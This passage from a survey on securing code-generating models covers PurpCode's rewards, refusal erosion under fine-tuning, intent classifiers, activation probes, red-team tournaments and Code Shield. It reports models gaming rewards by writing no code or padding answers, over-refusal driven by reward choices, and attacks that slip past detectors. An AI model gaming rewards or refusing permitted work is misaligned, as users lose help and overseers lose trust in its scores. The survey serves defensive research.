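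The winning defenders, from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, used PurpCode, which they also applied to larger open-weight models. It trains a model to reason about both failures in four steps:

1. **Write the rules.** The rules contain a procedure for working out what the user wants, a list of allowed and disallowed content, and hints about the weaknesses that a particular task invites. For the task of loading a YAML file, the hint would name CWE-20 and recommend `yaml.safe_load`. MITRE's catalogue has 943 weaknesses, too many to include every time, so each task comes only with the relevant hints.
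2. **Collect reasoning traces.** The model reads the rules and answers each task eight times, writing an analysis before each answer. Automatic checkers then grade the answers. CodeGuru looks for flaws in code, unit tests run the ordinary programs, and a language model judges whether an answer helps an attacker or wrongly refuses a harmless question. The developers keep one answer per task that passes, and drop the task if none does.
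3. **Train on the traces.** In this stage, which the team calls *rule learning*, the model learns to reproduce the approved analyses and answers through supervised fine-tuning. The prompt now contains only a short reminder of the general policy. Without the hints, the model has to recall the relevant weakness itself, much as in SecPI.
4. **Practise with rewards.** The model then trains with GRPO on a larger mix of tasks, and the same kinds of checkers score its answers.

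The 32-billion-parameter model trained on about 32,000 tasks in the rule-learning stage. The reinforcement learning stage used 78,000 tasks designed to induce insecure code, 8,000 attack requests, 46,000 ordinary coding tasks and 11,000 harmless questions about security. In a preliminary experiment, reinforcement learning without the rule-learning stage was ineffective because the original model could not produce good enough reasoning for the rewards to reinforce.

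To create the security tasks, the team collected about 92,000 pieces of real or machine-written Python code. CodeGuru confirmed flaws in 7,288 of them, covering 90 CWE weaknesses. DeepSeek-R1 turned the flawed pieces into requests likely to produce similar code. Some requests only describe a feature that is easy to build insecurely. Others ask for an insecure method outright or supply flawed code for the model to extend.

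The rules are strict enough that the model could refuse legitimate requests. They forbid showing insecure code even to teach people what to avoid. They also direct the model to refuse if the user's code contains a vulnerability, so it could refuse to help a developer who wants to fix one. The team's over-refusal tests consist mostly of short questions and requests for new code, so they would probably not reveal this problem.

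### A reward of 1, 0.8 or 0

At first, the developers rewarded any answer that passed every check with 1 and any other answer with 0. The model learned to write no code, as in REAL's early experiments. They therefore changed the reward for tasks designed to induce insecure code:

- **1** if the answer contains code and CodeGuru finds no flaw in it. The model has to write something to earn full marks.
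- **0.8** if the model refuses and writes no code. Some of these tasks deserve a refusal, and the developers considered refusing better than supplying vulnerable code.
- **0** for a violation, such as vulnerable code.

*PurpCode* gives reasons for this ordering but not for choosing 0.8. The number matters because it sets the probability of secure code above which a model should attempt a task. If the model's code for some task is secure with probability *p*, attempting the task earns *p* on average and refusing always earns 0.8, so refusing earns more whenever *p* is below 0.8, even if the user is honest. A higher value would make the model refuse more often, and a value of 0 would reward a refusal no more than insecure code.

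GRPO compares answers to the same task, so the effect of a refusal also depends on the other answers in its group. The table gives the advantages for two groups of four:

| Answers in the group | Secure code | Refusal | Vulnerable code |
|---|---|---|---|
| One secure, two refusals, one vulnerable | +0.91 | +0.39 | −1.69 |
| Three secure, one refusal | +0.58 | −1.73 | – |

In the first group, training makes refusals more likely because one of the alternatives was vulnerable. In the second, the model also completed the task safely, so training strongly discourages the refusal. If the model gets better at secure coding, the reward should therefore make it refuse less often.

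One of the paper's examples shows how this reward can still favour over-refusal. A user asks for a Python function, without security measures, that sends an email and reports whether it arrived, and the model refuses. The user may only have wanted a short script, and a secure function would have worked and earned the full reward.

The larger gap is that code for these tasks doesn't have to work, because PurpCode runs unit tests only on its ordinary coding tasks. Those tests should discourage broken code in general, but a response with only a few import lines would still earn a reward of 1 on these tasks if CodeGuru found nothing wrong with it.

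### What each stage changed

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-14B. Higher is better in every row.

| Test | Original | Rule learning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLMSec: no flaw found by CodeQL | 39.6% | 54.7% | 98.4% |
| CWEval (Python): works and withstands attack | 48.0% | 52.0% | 52.0% |
| Attack requests handled safely | 99.1% | 99.1% | 96.2% |
| Harmless cyber requests answered | 90.1% | 93.9% | 97.9% |
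| HumanEval+: ordinary coding | 79.9% | 81.1% | 82.4% |
| MBPP+: ordinary coding | 68.5% | 64.0% | 66.4% |

The trained model refused fewer harmless cyber requests than the original, so its security scores can't come from refusing more of everything. The drop is probably partly because training on the mixed data rewarded the model for answering harmless security questions. Its ordinary coding skill hardly changed overall, with a gain of 2.5 points on one test and a loss of 2.1 on the other.

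Rule learning, in which the model imitates approved traces, can make over-refusal much worse if training stops there. The 32-billion-parameter version answered 84.4% of the harmless cyber requests at the start, 62.5% after rule learning and 92.7% after reinforcement learning.

The 14-billion-parameter model also became slightly more likely to help attackers. On a test of 1,000 attack requests, its harmful answers rose from about 9 to about 38, lowering the share it handled safely by 2.9 points. The team attributes this to randomness on a test where most models score close to 100%. Chance in the training run is a plausible cause, because the same model scored 99.2% when the team selected its training tasks differently, and the larger model improved slightly. But a difference of about 29 answers in 1,000 is too large to dismiss as a few unlucky prompts.

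### Two security tests that disagree

On CodeLMSec, reinforcement learning seemed to make nearly all of the 14-billion-parameter model's code secure. On CWEval, the whole training process raised the model's score by 4 points. The Python scores are all multiples of 4, so the test probably had 25 tasks and the gain was one more passing program.

The reward probably explains much of this result, because PurpCode trained the model to write code in which an analyser finds no problems, and CodeLMSec measures almost exactly that. The training used CodeGuru and the test used CodeQL, so the model did more than learn the quirks of one tool. But a high CodeLMSec score can mean little, since SafeCoder scored 97.9% in the same comparison while only 20% of its CWEval programs passed.

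The tests also check for different things. One of the most common flaws in PurpCode's training data is a *resource leak*, such as a file that may stay open if the program hits an error. Analysers readily flag these leaks, and fixing them is good practice, but doing so may not stop any of the attacks in CWEval.

The contrast is even sharper between different models. The 32-billion-parameter PurpCode model scored 94.8% on CodeLMSec, far above DeepSeek-R1's 57.8%. But on CWEval's Python tasks it scored 48%, the lowest of six models, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 84% and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 76%. *PurpCode* attributes the low score to the model's weaker general coding ability, which is reasonable, since the original Qwen model scored only 40%. These CWEval comparisons appear in the version of the paper written for the challenge, but not in the corresponding table of the other version.

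PurpCode clearly reduced the flaws that analysers detect, but there is little evidence that it produced more programs that are both working and secure. It doesn't seem to have produced fewer of them either, whereas SafeCoder did. CWEval has only 25 tasks, so it could easily miss a moderate improvement. A larger test of the same kind would be more useful than another analyser score.

### Results from the Amazon Nova AI Challenge

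The challenge tested the 8-billion-parameter PurpCode model against people who were trying to find its weaknesses. Each of three tournaments produced about 1,000 recorded conversations of up to five turns, which the team used to compare its stages of training:

| Attacks from | Before PurpCode training | Rule learning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament 1 | 32.2% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
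| Tournament 2 | 33.1% | 84.1% | 97.8% |
| Tournament 3 | 32.8% | 66.7% | 81.3% |

The percentages show how often the model withstood the attack. Both trained versions did worst against the attacks from the final tournament, when the attackers had had two tournaments to learn what worked. A high score against old attacks is therefore weak evidence that a model will withstand new ones. Simple text filters on the input and output changed these results by only about one percentage point. The team also found that when an output filter wrongly replaced a safe answer with a refusal, the model sometimes gave an unsafe answer later in the conversation.

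Attacks that build up over several turns remained harder to resist, perhaps because PurpCode's reinforcement learning used only single-turn requests. The 32-billion-parameter model withstood 87.8% of one kind of multi-turn attack. One version of the paper reports that Claude Sonnet 4 did better on the same attack, at 95.1%, while the other reports that it did worse, at 70.7%.

*Secure and Useful Models are Reasonable*, by Naik, Xie and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, describes a system that splits the work between two models. The first reasons about a written policy and either refuses or answers. The second reads any code in the answer and repairs vulnerabilities. The team argues that one model doing both jobs tends to become less useful, and that a separate reviewer helps because it can see the whole program at once. In the second tournament, their system withstood 86.7% of attacks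 and kept 97.5% of its usefulness on ordinary tasks. These results aren't directly comparable with PurpCode's because the attackers adapted their attempts to each team's model.

The Carnegie Mellon team also encountered reward hacking. The team halved the helpfulness score in its reward when the model's answer lacked code and a reference answer from Claude included it, or the reverse. The model also learned to write much longer answers, which triggered fewer warnings, so the team reduced the reward for answers over 800 tokens.

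When Naik and colleagues added ordinary tasks to supervised fine-tuning, performance on those tasks fell, even though they had instructed the teacher model not to refuse them. In reinforcement learning, adding ordinary tasks helped. Training on attacks alone reduced coding ability by 10% on one test, and including ordinary tasks nearly eliminated the decline. The reward for those tasks was based on running the code, with 1.5 for solving a problem that the earlier model had failed, 1 for solving one that the earlier model had also solved, and −1 for failing one that the earlier model had solved. PurpCode also ran the code for its ordinary tasks. The evidence comes from only two teams, but ordinary tasks may preserve a model's usefulness better when its results are checked during training than when it only imitates a teacher's answers.

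Another defending team built AlquistCoder, which routes requests according to their apparent intent instead of relying on one model's judgement.

### How later fine-tuning erodes refusal

A model that reliably refuses malicious requests at release may become less reliable after fine-tuning. Many companies let customers fine-tune a model on their own data, which changes the same weights that produce refusals. This can weaken refusals accidentally, as when ProSec's training in secure coding made a model handle fewer attack requests safely. A customer can also weaken them deliberately.

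In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) deliberately fine-tuned five open-weight models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on 300 harmful requests with compliant answers. The models' average rate of compliance with requests for malicious code or similar help rose from 52% to 95%.

Training Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on 300 harmful examples from general, non-coding subjects weakened its refusal of malicious coding requests more than training it on either of two sets about cyberattacks did. A company that screened its customers' training data only for malicious code would therefore miss other data that can make a model write malicious code.

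Tian and colleagues then tested whether the models still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. They trained *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on 300 harmful and 300 harmless requests, and measured their AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one. Even after harmful fine-tuning, the probes scored above 0.97 on the later layers of all three models tested, although the same models complied with at least 96% of the harmful requests on one benchmark.

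The models complied even though their internal states still encoded the harm, so harmful fine-tuning did not erase the information a refusal would need. This does not show that the models recognize that complying is wrong. A probe can separate harmful requests from harmless ones if their subjects or vocabulary differ, and any model that understands the requests will encode those differences. The researchers also trained a new probe for each version of a model, so the information may now take a different form from the one that used to lead to a refusal.

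A model can also begin a refusal and then comply anyway. After fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on one of the cyberattack sets, Tian and colleagues selected 32 requests for which the model was at least 90% likely to open with a refusal. It went on to produce harmful content for 22 of them. A defence that protects only the first words of an answer would therefore fail to prevent many harmful answers.

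### SAFEHOLD's two training terms

Tian and colleagues propose SAFEHOLD, a defence that adds two terms to the loss while a company fine-tunes a model on a customer's data. It needs only eight harmful requests, which the company chooses in advance, and one fixed refusal that begins "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that."

The first term, *decision-boundary anchoring*, keeps the start of the answer close to what the original model would have produced. For each of the eight requests, it compares the probabilities of every possible first token before and during fine-tuning:

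Anchoring loss = average over the eight requests of Σ *p*(*v*) log(*p*(*v*) / *q*(*v*))

Here *q*(*v*) is the original model's probability for token *v*, and *p*(*v*) is the current model's. Suppose the only possible openings are "I'm" and "Sure", and the original model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. If customer training has changed these to 0.2 and 0.8, the sum is 0.2 × log(0.2/0.9) + 0.8 × log(0.8/0.1), or about 1.36. It returns to 0 if the model goes back to its original probabilities.

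The second term, *refusal-path reinforcement*, trains the model to complete the refusal. It is the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss on the fixed refusal text:

Path loss = −average log P(next token of the refusal, given the request and the refusal so far)

The model then trains on the sum of all three parts:

Total loss = customer's loss + 0.6 × anchoring loss + 1.0 × path loss

The company doesn't have to work out which customers are malicious, because it applies the same two terms to everyone. The finished model runs with no extra checks.

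The table shows averages for the five models. LiSA, which alternates customer training with safety training, prevented harmful answers better than the other four rival defences.

| Model | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.0% | 4.3% | 42.0% |
| Harmful fine-tuning, no defence | 95.1% | 59.0% | 38.2% |
| LiSA | 47.4% | 10.8% | 34.8% |
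| SAFEHOLD | 23.1% | 2.7% | 48.4% |

With SAFEHOLD, the models complied with fewer harmful requests after harmful training than they had before it. They still answered almost a quarter of harmful requests, with rates ranging from 10% for Llama 3.2 3B to 39% for Mistral 7B.

Both terms contributed. Anchoring alone left the rate at 71.9%, and the path loss alone left it at 43.3%. Combining anchoring with training on only the first token of the refusal left it at 61.7%, so most of the benefit came from training on the complete refusal. This fits the earlier finding that models often start to refuse and then comply.

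Two of the other results are hard to explain. Models trained to comply with harmful requests refused 59% of harmless ones, and eight refusals improved coding. Llama 3.1 8B's HumanEval score rose from 37.2% to 50.0% under SAFEHOLD, although neither the harmful examples nor the refusals were meant to teach programming. Tian and colleagues don't explain either result.

The method also looks sensitive to its settings. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B answered an average of 34.8% of harmful requests with the path loss weighted at 1.0, but 69.7% at 0.5 and 59.2% at 2.0. The researchers compared the settings with a single random seed and on the same benchmarks they used for their main results, so the chosen values may work better on those tests than on a new model.

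The main experiments used only harmful training data, so they don't show whether SAFEHOLD would hinder an honest customer who wants to train the model on a specialised task. SAFEHOLD also works only when the company controls the training, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it without the two extra terms.

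## Detecting malicious intent in requests

A company that runs a model as a service can supplement trained refusals with an intent classifier placed in front of the model, as Anthropic and OpenAI do. It can then make the classifier stricter or replace it without retraining the model.

### From a score to a decision

The simplest detectors read only the latest message. Others read the whole conversation, which helps when a request depends on earlier messages, such as "now write the code for that". An *activation probe*, like those Tian and colleagues trained, reads the model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes for each token. The probe can detect a harmful request even when the model would answer it.

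Most detectors return a score, and the operator sets thresholds that determine how the service responds. Suppose a service answers normally below 0.4, gives a limited answer with a warning from 0.4 to 0.8, and refuses above 0.8. If a request to scan a network for open ports scored 0.55, it would get the limited answer. If the operator lowered the upper threshold to 0.5, the service would refuse the same request.

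A lower threshold catches more attackers and stops more honest users, so the operator has to decide how much each error matters. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, made this choice explicit when they built detectors for cyberattack requests at Google DeepMind. They chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates:

Weighted error = Σ (weight × error rate) / Σ weights

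False positives on ordinary prompts had a weight of 50, missed attacks a weight of 5, and false positives on harmless security requests a weight of 2. One more percentage point of false positives on ordinary prompts counted as much as 10 more points of missed attacks, or 25 more points of false positives on harmless security requests. This weighting suits a service whose users mostly do work unrelated to security, but it gives honest security workers little protection against having their requests wrongly flagged.

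The chance of a false positive grows with the length of a session. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages and its errors are independent, a harmless session of 50 messages has about a 40% chance of being flagged at least once. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets thresholds by session, so that at most 1% or 5% of the harmless sessions in a validation set trigger a flag.

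### Keyword rules and small classifiers

Keyword rules take almost no compute, but they only catch phrasings that someone anticipated. *The Mirror Design Pattern* (2026) reports that 99.2% of the inputs flagged by 75 hand-written patterns were attacks, but the patterns caught only 14.1% of all attacks. These attacks were prompt injections, which are text written to override a model's instructions, so the rates for cyber requests may differ.

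A broader keyword list catches more requests, but it detects their subject, which is a poor guide to intent. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) describes a list of 795 terms for finding security-related text in training data. Even for that easier task, some terms were too general, and the English list missed text in other languages.

Small classifiers can learn to detect malicious intent from labelled examples. *Adversarial Distilled Retrieval-Augmented Guarding Model for Online Malicious Intent Detection* (Guo, Bian and colleagues, 2025) describes one built at Apple with 149 million parameters. It takes less than 6 milliseconds per request while handling 300 requests a second. For each request, it retrieves similar labelled examples and uses them as extra input. This can help with requests for songs like "I Deserve to Bleed", which a classifier might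 flag as harmful if it doesn't recognise the title. On ten general safety tests, it achieved 98.5% of the performance of a 7-billion-parameter classifier, but those tests provide little evidence of how well it handles cyber requests.

### AlquistCoder's three routes

Kobza, Černý and colleagues, in *AlquistCoder*, describe a small classifier made for coding requests. They built it at the Czech Technical University for the Amazon Nova AI Challenge, the contest that PurpCode won. It reads the user's messages and chooses one of three routes:

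- **Benign:** the coding model answers in full.
- **Malicious:** the coding model writes a polite refusal.
- **Security-sensitive:** the coding model gives a short answer without detailed explanation, on the theory that attackers can do less with a short answer.

On the first and third routes, a separate check then looks for vulnerabilities in the code.

The security-sensitive route gives short answers to dual-use requests, as an alternative to helping fully or refusing. The theory behind it is doubtful because a short answer can contain a working exploit, and a defender may need the explanation more than the code. The published results don't measure whether the short answers were less useful to attackers.

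The team trained the classifier on about 220,000 samples, mostly written by language models. Some samples were conversations in which each message looked innocent but the sequence revealed a harmful goal. Others contained a malicious request among unrelated harmless ones.

The classifier let through 98.5% to 100% of legitimate requests on the sponsor's tests, and it blocked 95% of openly malicious requests from an automated attacker. But when the team ran it on prompts that human opponents had sent during the tournaments, it blocked only 14.5%, labelled another 4.5% as sensitive and passed the remaining 81% as benign.

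This drop is less alarming given that most of the opponents' prompts asked for ordinary programs that are easy to write insecurely. Kobza and colleagues argue that the classifier was largely right to pass these prompts because a secure answer was possible. But they didn't report how many of the passed prompts were malicious, so the result doesn't show how well the classifier handles skilled attackers.

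The sponsor's tests also understated how often the system refused harmless requests. On CyberSecEval's test of 750 harmless requests that resemble attacks, the full system refused 12.0%, compared with 3.87% without its classifiers. Reading the whole conversation also led an early version to refuse 36.5% of harmless requests that came after malicious ones, but a later version refused only 1.7%.

### Prompted models and activation probes

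An operator can also give a general language model a written policy and use it to judge each request. The operator can then change the policy just by editing the text. But this second model has to process all the same text as the main model, which Kramár and colleagues say could double the cost if the two are similarly capable.

A probe avoids most of this cost because the main model has already computed the activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each token's activations *x* by learned weights *w* and adds a constant *b*:

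Token score = *w* · *x* + *b*

The probe then combines the token scores and converts the result to a probability. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the main model, with almost no extra computation.

How the probe combines the scores can determine whether it catches a malicious request. Suppose a prompt contains 10,000 tokens, and the ten that ask for an attack score +5 while the rest score −1. The average is −0.99, so a probe that uses the average would pass the request. Kramár and colleagues' preferred probe averages the scores over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest result, which here is +5.

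The table compares both designs with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which judged the same requests using a written prompt. The last row covers attacks that another model disguised as part of a story.

| Error | Averaging probe | Windowed probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding prompts flagged | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security requests flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attack requests missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
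| Attack requests in very long prompts missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks that build up over several turns missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Disguised attacks missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The windowed probe was almost as accurate overall as Gemini 2.5 Flash, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. It was weaker on requests whose harm only becomes clear from a whole conversation or story, possibly because its ten-token window is too short. Google has since used these findings to deploy probes in Gemini.

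At Reflection AI, Alfano and colleagues built a probe with a longer memory, the Iris Cyber Probe, to monitor the company's Beam model. It updates a running summary as it reads each token, so its score can reflect earlier messages. It also reads the model's output and can flag an answer partway through. The probe has only about 350,000 trainable parameters.

In long sessions where models used tools and ran commands, the probe caught 93.1% of the harmful passages, while Kimi K3, a language model working from a written policy, caught 72.7%. The comparison favours the probe because the same automated procedure labelled both the test and the more than one million passages used to train the probe. The probe could therefore learn that procedure's particular judgements, while Kimi K3 had only the policy.

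The next table uses outside data: 1,000 attack requests and 750 harmless security requests from CyberSecEval, plus 3,217 ordinary coding sessions. The strict setting uses a threshold that flagged at most 1% of harmless validation sessions, and the loose setting uses one that flagged at most 5%.

| Detector | Setting | Attack requests caught | Harmless security requests flagged | Ordinary sessions flagged |
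|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Cyber Probe | Loose | 78.7% | 5.73% | 0.56% |
| Iris Cyber Probe | Strict | 67.6% | 2.00% | 0.09% |
| Kimi K3 | Loose | 75.5% | 2.93% | 0.03% |
| Kimi K3 | Strict | 57.6% | 0.13% | 0.00% |

On these shorter requests, Kimi K3 made fewer false positives for a given level of detection, and two other language models did about as well. The probe's advantage seems limited to the long sessions it was trained on. (Kimi K3 scored each ordinary session as a whole, while the probe scored every token, so the last column is a looser comparison.)

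The probe was fast, but it still slowed the main model. When it shared the main model's processors with 64 users connected, output fell by 4.8% and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. When the probe had its own processor, output fell by 0.6%.

Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that had succeeded against Beam. When they counted an attack as blocked if the probe flagged it by the end of the answer, the success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. The attacker had received no feedback from the probe, so an attacker that could adapt to it would probably succeed more often.

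Probes can also learn to detect the phrasing of malicious requests rather than their harmful content. *False Sense of Security* (2025) tested probes trained to separate malicious requests from general harmless instructions. When the researchers removed the harmful content from the malicious requests but kept their phrasing, accuracy on one small model, Gemma 3 4B, fell from about 99% to between 8% and 25%, because the probes still flagged most of the harmless versions. Xue and colleagues found the same problem when they trained models to refuse, and their remedy of matching harmless examples to the harmful ones would probably help here too. Kramár and colleagues included harmless security requests in their training data, but their windowed probe still flagged 6.7% of such requests in the test.

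### Stating the intent before the verdict

If detectors react too much to surface wording, one possible remedy is to make them first write down what the user wants. Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, tested this with 1,275 prompts that were hard for an earlier classifier to judge. For each prompt, people wrote a sentence describing the user's goal and labelled the prompt safe or harmful. The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B to produce the goal followed by the label.

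They tried several kinds of training. In preference optimisation, the model learned to prefer the human description to its own mistaken ones. In reinforcement learning, the reward multiplied separate scores for format, label, length and intent:

Reward = format × label × length × intent

Another language model scored the description of the intent by comparing it with the human version. A wrong label made the reward zero, however good the description was.

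The table shows each version's average F1 on five general safety tests. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful prompts caught, and a perfect score is 1.

| Training | F1 | Time per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.749 | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.792 | 4.7 ms |
| Preference optimisation | 0.812 | 5.5 ms |
| Reinforcement learning, rewarding format and label | 0.818 | – |
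| Reinforcement learning, full reward | 0.836 | 25.3 ms |

The best version beat GPT-5.4, a far larger model that scored 0.815 without special training. The last two rows give the clearest evidence that accurate intent descriptions help. Both versions had to state an intent, but only the second received a higher reward for describing it accurately. The gain is small, and the confidence intervals overlap slightly. The preference optimisation result is weaker than it looks because the researchers selected that model from ten runs that averaged 0.795, almost the same as supervised fine-tuning.

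The fine-tuned model often missed harmful prompts because it accepted the user's cover story and recorded it as the intent. In other cases, it described a harmless goal correctly but still labelled the prompt harmful, apparently because of an alarming word. The human labels have limits too, since two people judging the same prompt agreed only moderately on whether it was harmful (kappa = 0.55). The tests covered toxic language and other general harms, so they don't show how much the method would help with cyber requests.

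Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025), in *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*, applied the idea to the model that writes the answer. Their method, Intent-FT, has three steps:

1. A teacher model receives a disguised harmful request along with the plain version behind it. It explains how the first conceals the second, then writes a safe response.
2. The teacher writes similar descriptions of intent for harmless requests and then answers them normally.
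3. The target model learns from both sets to describe the intent of every request before it responds.

The descriptions don't classify requests as safe or harmful. Yeo and colleagues left this out because a mistake at that point could lead the model to refuse an honest user. They used only 100 disguised requests and, for the two open-weight models, 500 harmless ones.

The table shows the share of 100 harmful instructions for which the PAIR attack succeeded. PAIR uses another language model to keep rewriting a request until it works. In the middle column, the model was told to analyse intent but received no training.

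| Model | No defence | Instruction only | Intent-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88% | 32% | 19% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99% | 89% | 22% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 98% | 60% | 40% |

Training helped much more than the instruction for Qwen, and moderately for the other two models. Another attack still succeeded 49% of the time against the trained Qwen model. Yeo and colleagues also report that Intent-FT caused fewer refusals of harmless requests than rival defences.

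In these tests, the text of each request contained a disguised harmful goal. Many dual-use requests contain no sign of one. Ferrao and colleagues compared the fine-tuned model with three more advanced methods and found that about 30% of its errors remained under all three. Dual-use requests were prominent among those errors.

### Why most flags can be wrong

A collection of malicious requests, such as the prompt bank by Young and Moody, can show how many attacks a detector misses. The detector's effect on honest users also depends on how rare attacks are. For example, if 1,000 of a million requests are malicious, a detector that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag 950 malicious requests and 9,990 honest ones. If a second check of the flagged requests keeps 95% of the correct flags and 5% of the false ones, about 900 malicious requests and 500 honest ones remain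 flagged.

| Stage | Malicious requests | Honest requests | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 1,000 | 999,000 | – |
| Flagged by the detector | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| Still flagged after the second check | about 903 | about 500 | 64% |

If the service refused everyone the first detector flagged, it would turn away more than ten honest users for each attacker. The second check removes most of these errors and runs on only about 1% of the traffic, but it also raises the number of missed attacks from 50 to almost 100.

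For half of its flags to be correct, the first detector could wrongly flag at most about 0.095% of honest requests. At its strict setting, the Iris Cyber Probe came close to this rate, flagging three of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions, but it missed about a third of the attack requests from CyberSecEval. That many sessions are also too few to confirm such a low rate, since Alfano and colleagues calculate that a detector with no false positives among them could still have a true false-positive rate of 0.12%.

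The 64% also assumes that the two checks make independent errors. But many of the honest requests that reach the second check will be security work that resembles an attack. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 0.3% of ordinary coding prompts but 14.1% of harmless security requests. If the second check kept 14.1% of the false flags instead of 5%, about 1,400 honest users would still be flagged, and only 39% of the flags would be correct.

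Two detectors can share errors for other reasons. Language models labelled the training data for the Iris Cyber Probe, so a second check by a similar language model could repeat the labellers' mistakes. Alfano and colleagues found that both probes and language models performed worse later in long sessions. Kramár and colleagues found that disguised attacks were hard for both of the better detectors in their tests.

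The detectors' errors don't overlap completely, though. Kramár and colleagues used their windowed probe's result in clear cases and sent the uncertain 8% to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination made fewer errors than either detector alone, although the margins of error were wide. An operator should therefore measure the second check on the requests that the first one flags, because its error rate on those may differ from its average.

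### When the text does not reveal intent

More accurate detectors can't recover information missing from a request, and an attacker can supply false information, for example by claiming that a network's owner gave permission for a scan. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* that refusals should therefore depend on what the answer would do. Most of the team works at Irregular, an AI security company.

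Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome* describes two requests that each asked a model to search a company's cloud storage for files that might contain passwords, download them and delete the access logs. Three leading models refused one request and carried out the other because the requests' introductions stated different purposes.

This is a strong argument against trusting reassurances, which an attacker can easily fake. It is a weaker argument against considering admissions, because someone who openly describes a crime has provided real evidence. But an attacker who is refused can delete the admission and try again, so refusing on that basis alone offers little protection.

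The framework rates each request on five properties. The table applies them to a request from a user who has installed a security patch and wants an exploit to test the patch. The ratings in the last column are rough, based on the framework's definitions and examples.

| Property | Meaning | Exploit to verify a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the answer would complete | Meaningful: it does the main technical work, but an attacker still needs a target |
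| Offensive risk | The harm if the user is an attacker | Low for a small internal tool, high for widely used server software |
| Technical complexity | The expertise the answer supplies | Often several years' experience |
| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve security | Moderate: it concerns one flaw |
| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often honest users ask for this | Occasional |

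One of Irregular's sample policies allows a request only if its offensive risk is low and its defensive benefit is at least moderate. Under that policy, the user could test a small internal tool but not widely used server software, where a failed patch would matter most. A more permissive policy would help that user, but it would also give an exploit to an attacker targeting unpatched machines.

The framework makes the operator choose openly and treat identical requests alike, though it doesn't remove this conflict. It can also point to a safer answer, such as a test that only shows whether the flaw still exists on the user's own copy. This test would tell a defender most of what they need but help an attacker less than an exploit that takes control of a remote machine. Linder and colleagues likewise suggest that models could give partial answers instead of choosing between full help and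 refusal.

The ratings are hard to make consistently. Experts labeled the requests by hand and disagreed on some ratings, especially how often legitimate users would make a given request. Rating this frequency also reintroduces a weak estimate of intent, because a request that honest users rarely make is more likely to come from an attacker. Linder and colleagues don't report how many attackers and defenders a policy based on the framework would stop, so it's unclear whether such a policy would work better than an intent classifier.

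The framework also assesses each request separately, so it can miss a harmful job that an attacker has split into harmless-looking parts. Linder and colleagues recommend adding controls that check requests together. They also propose giving more access to users who have verified their identity, which would let a service use evidence from outside the request.

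## Checking generated code before it is used

An output filter checks the code instead of the request, so it can catch insecure code generated for an honest developer, whose request an intent classifier would rightly allow. Most output filters are static analysers that a company runs between its model and the user. An analyser's mistakes matter more here than in a benchmark, where they only distort a score, because they let flaws reach the user or block working programs.

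### How Code Shield scans a program

Meta released Code Shield in April 2024 alongside its Llama 3 models. It uses the analyser that Bhatt and colleagues wrote for CyberSecEval, which can read incomplete code. That matters because models often return fragments. According to Meta's *CodeShield* page, each piece of code goes through up to two scans before the product acts:

1. **Fast scan.** Simple pattern rules look for suspicious code and finish in under 100 milliseconds.
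2. **Deeper scan.** If the first scan finds something, a fuller static analysis follows. It takes about 300 milliseconds on average.
3. **Action.** If the code still looks insecure, the product can show a warning or withhold the code.

In Meta's own products, the fast scan is enough for about 90% of inputs, and the typical total delay is under 70 milliseconds, which is short compared with the time a model takes to write a program. Meta wrote in an earlier description, reproduced on Socket's *codeshield* page, that over 98% of traffic needed no deeper scan. It doesn't explain the change. Only suspicious code reaches the deeper scan, so that scan can dismiss a false alarm but can't find a flaw that the fast scan missed.

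Meta's published accuracy figures for the analyser, 96% precision and 79% recall, still come from Bhatt and colleagues' 2023 test. As with intent classifiers, precision would probably be lower in daily use, where insecure code is rarer than in a test designed to provoke it. If 300 of 1,000 programs were insecure, about the rate in their tests, the analyser would catch 237 of them and wrongly flag about 10 of the 700 safe ones. If only 20 were insecure and its error rates stayed the same, it would catch 16 and wrongly flag about 14, so nearly half its flags would be wrong.

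Even a correct flag may not identify a vulnerability that an attacker could exploit. The rules cover risky coding practices in general, and some of the code they match is untidy but harmless.

Code Shield is still in use, though no longer as a separate product. piwheels' *codeshield* (2024) page lists no release of the standalone package after 19 April 2024. Meta has since built Code Shield into LlamaFirewall, a set of safeguards for AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out a task in several steps. Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025) report in *LlamaFirewall* that Meta runs the whole set in production.

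### One rule and three programs

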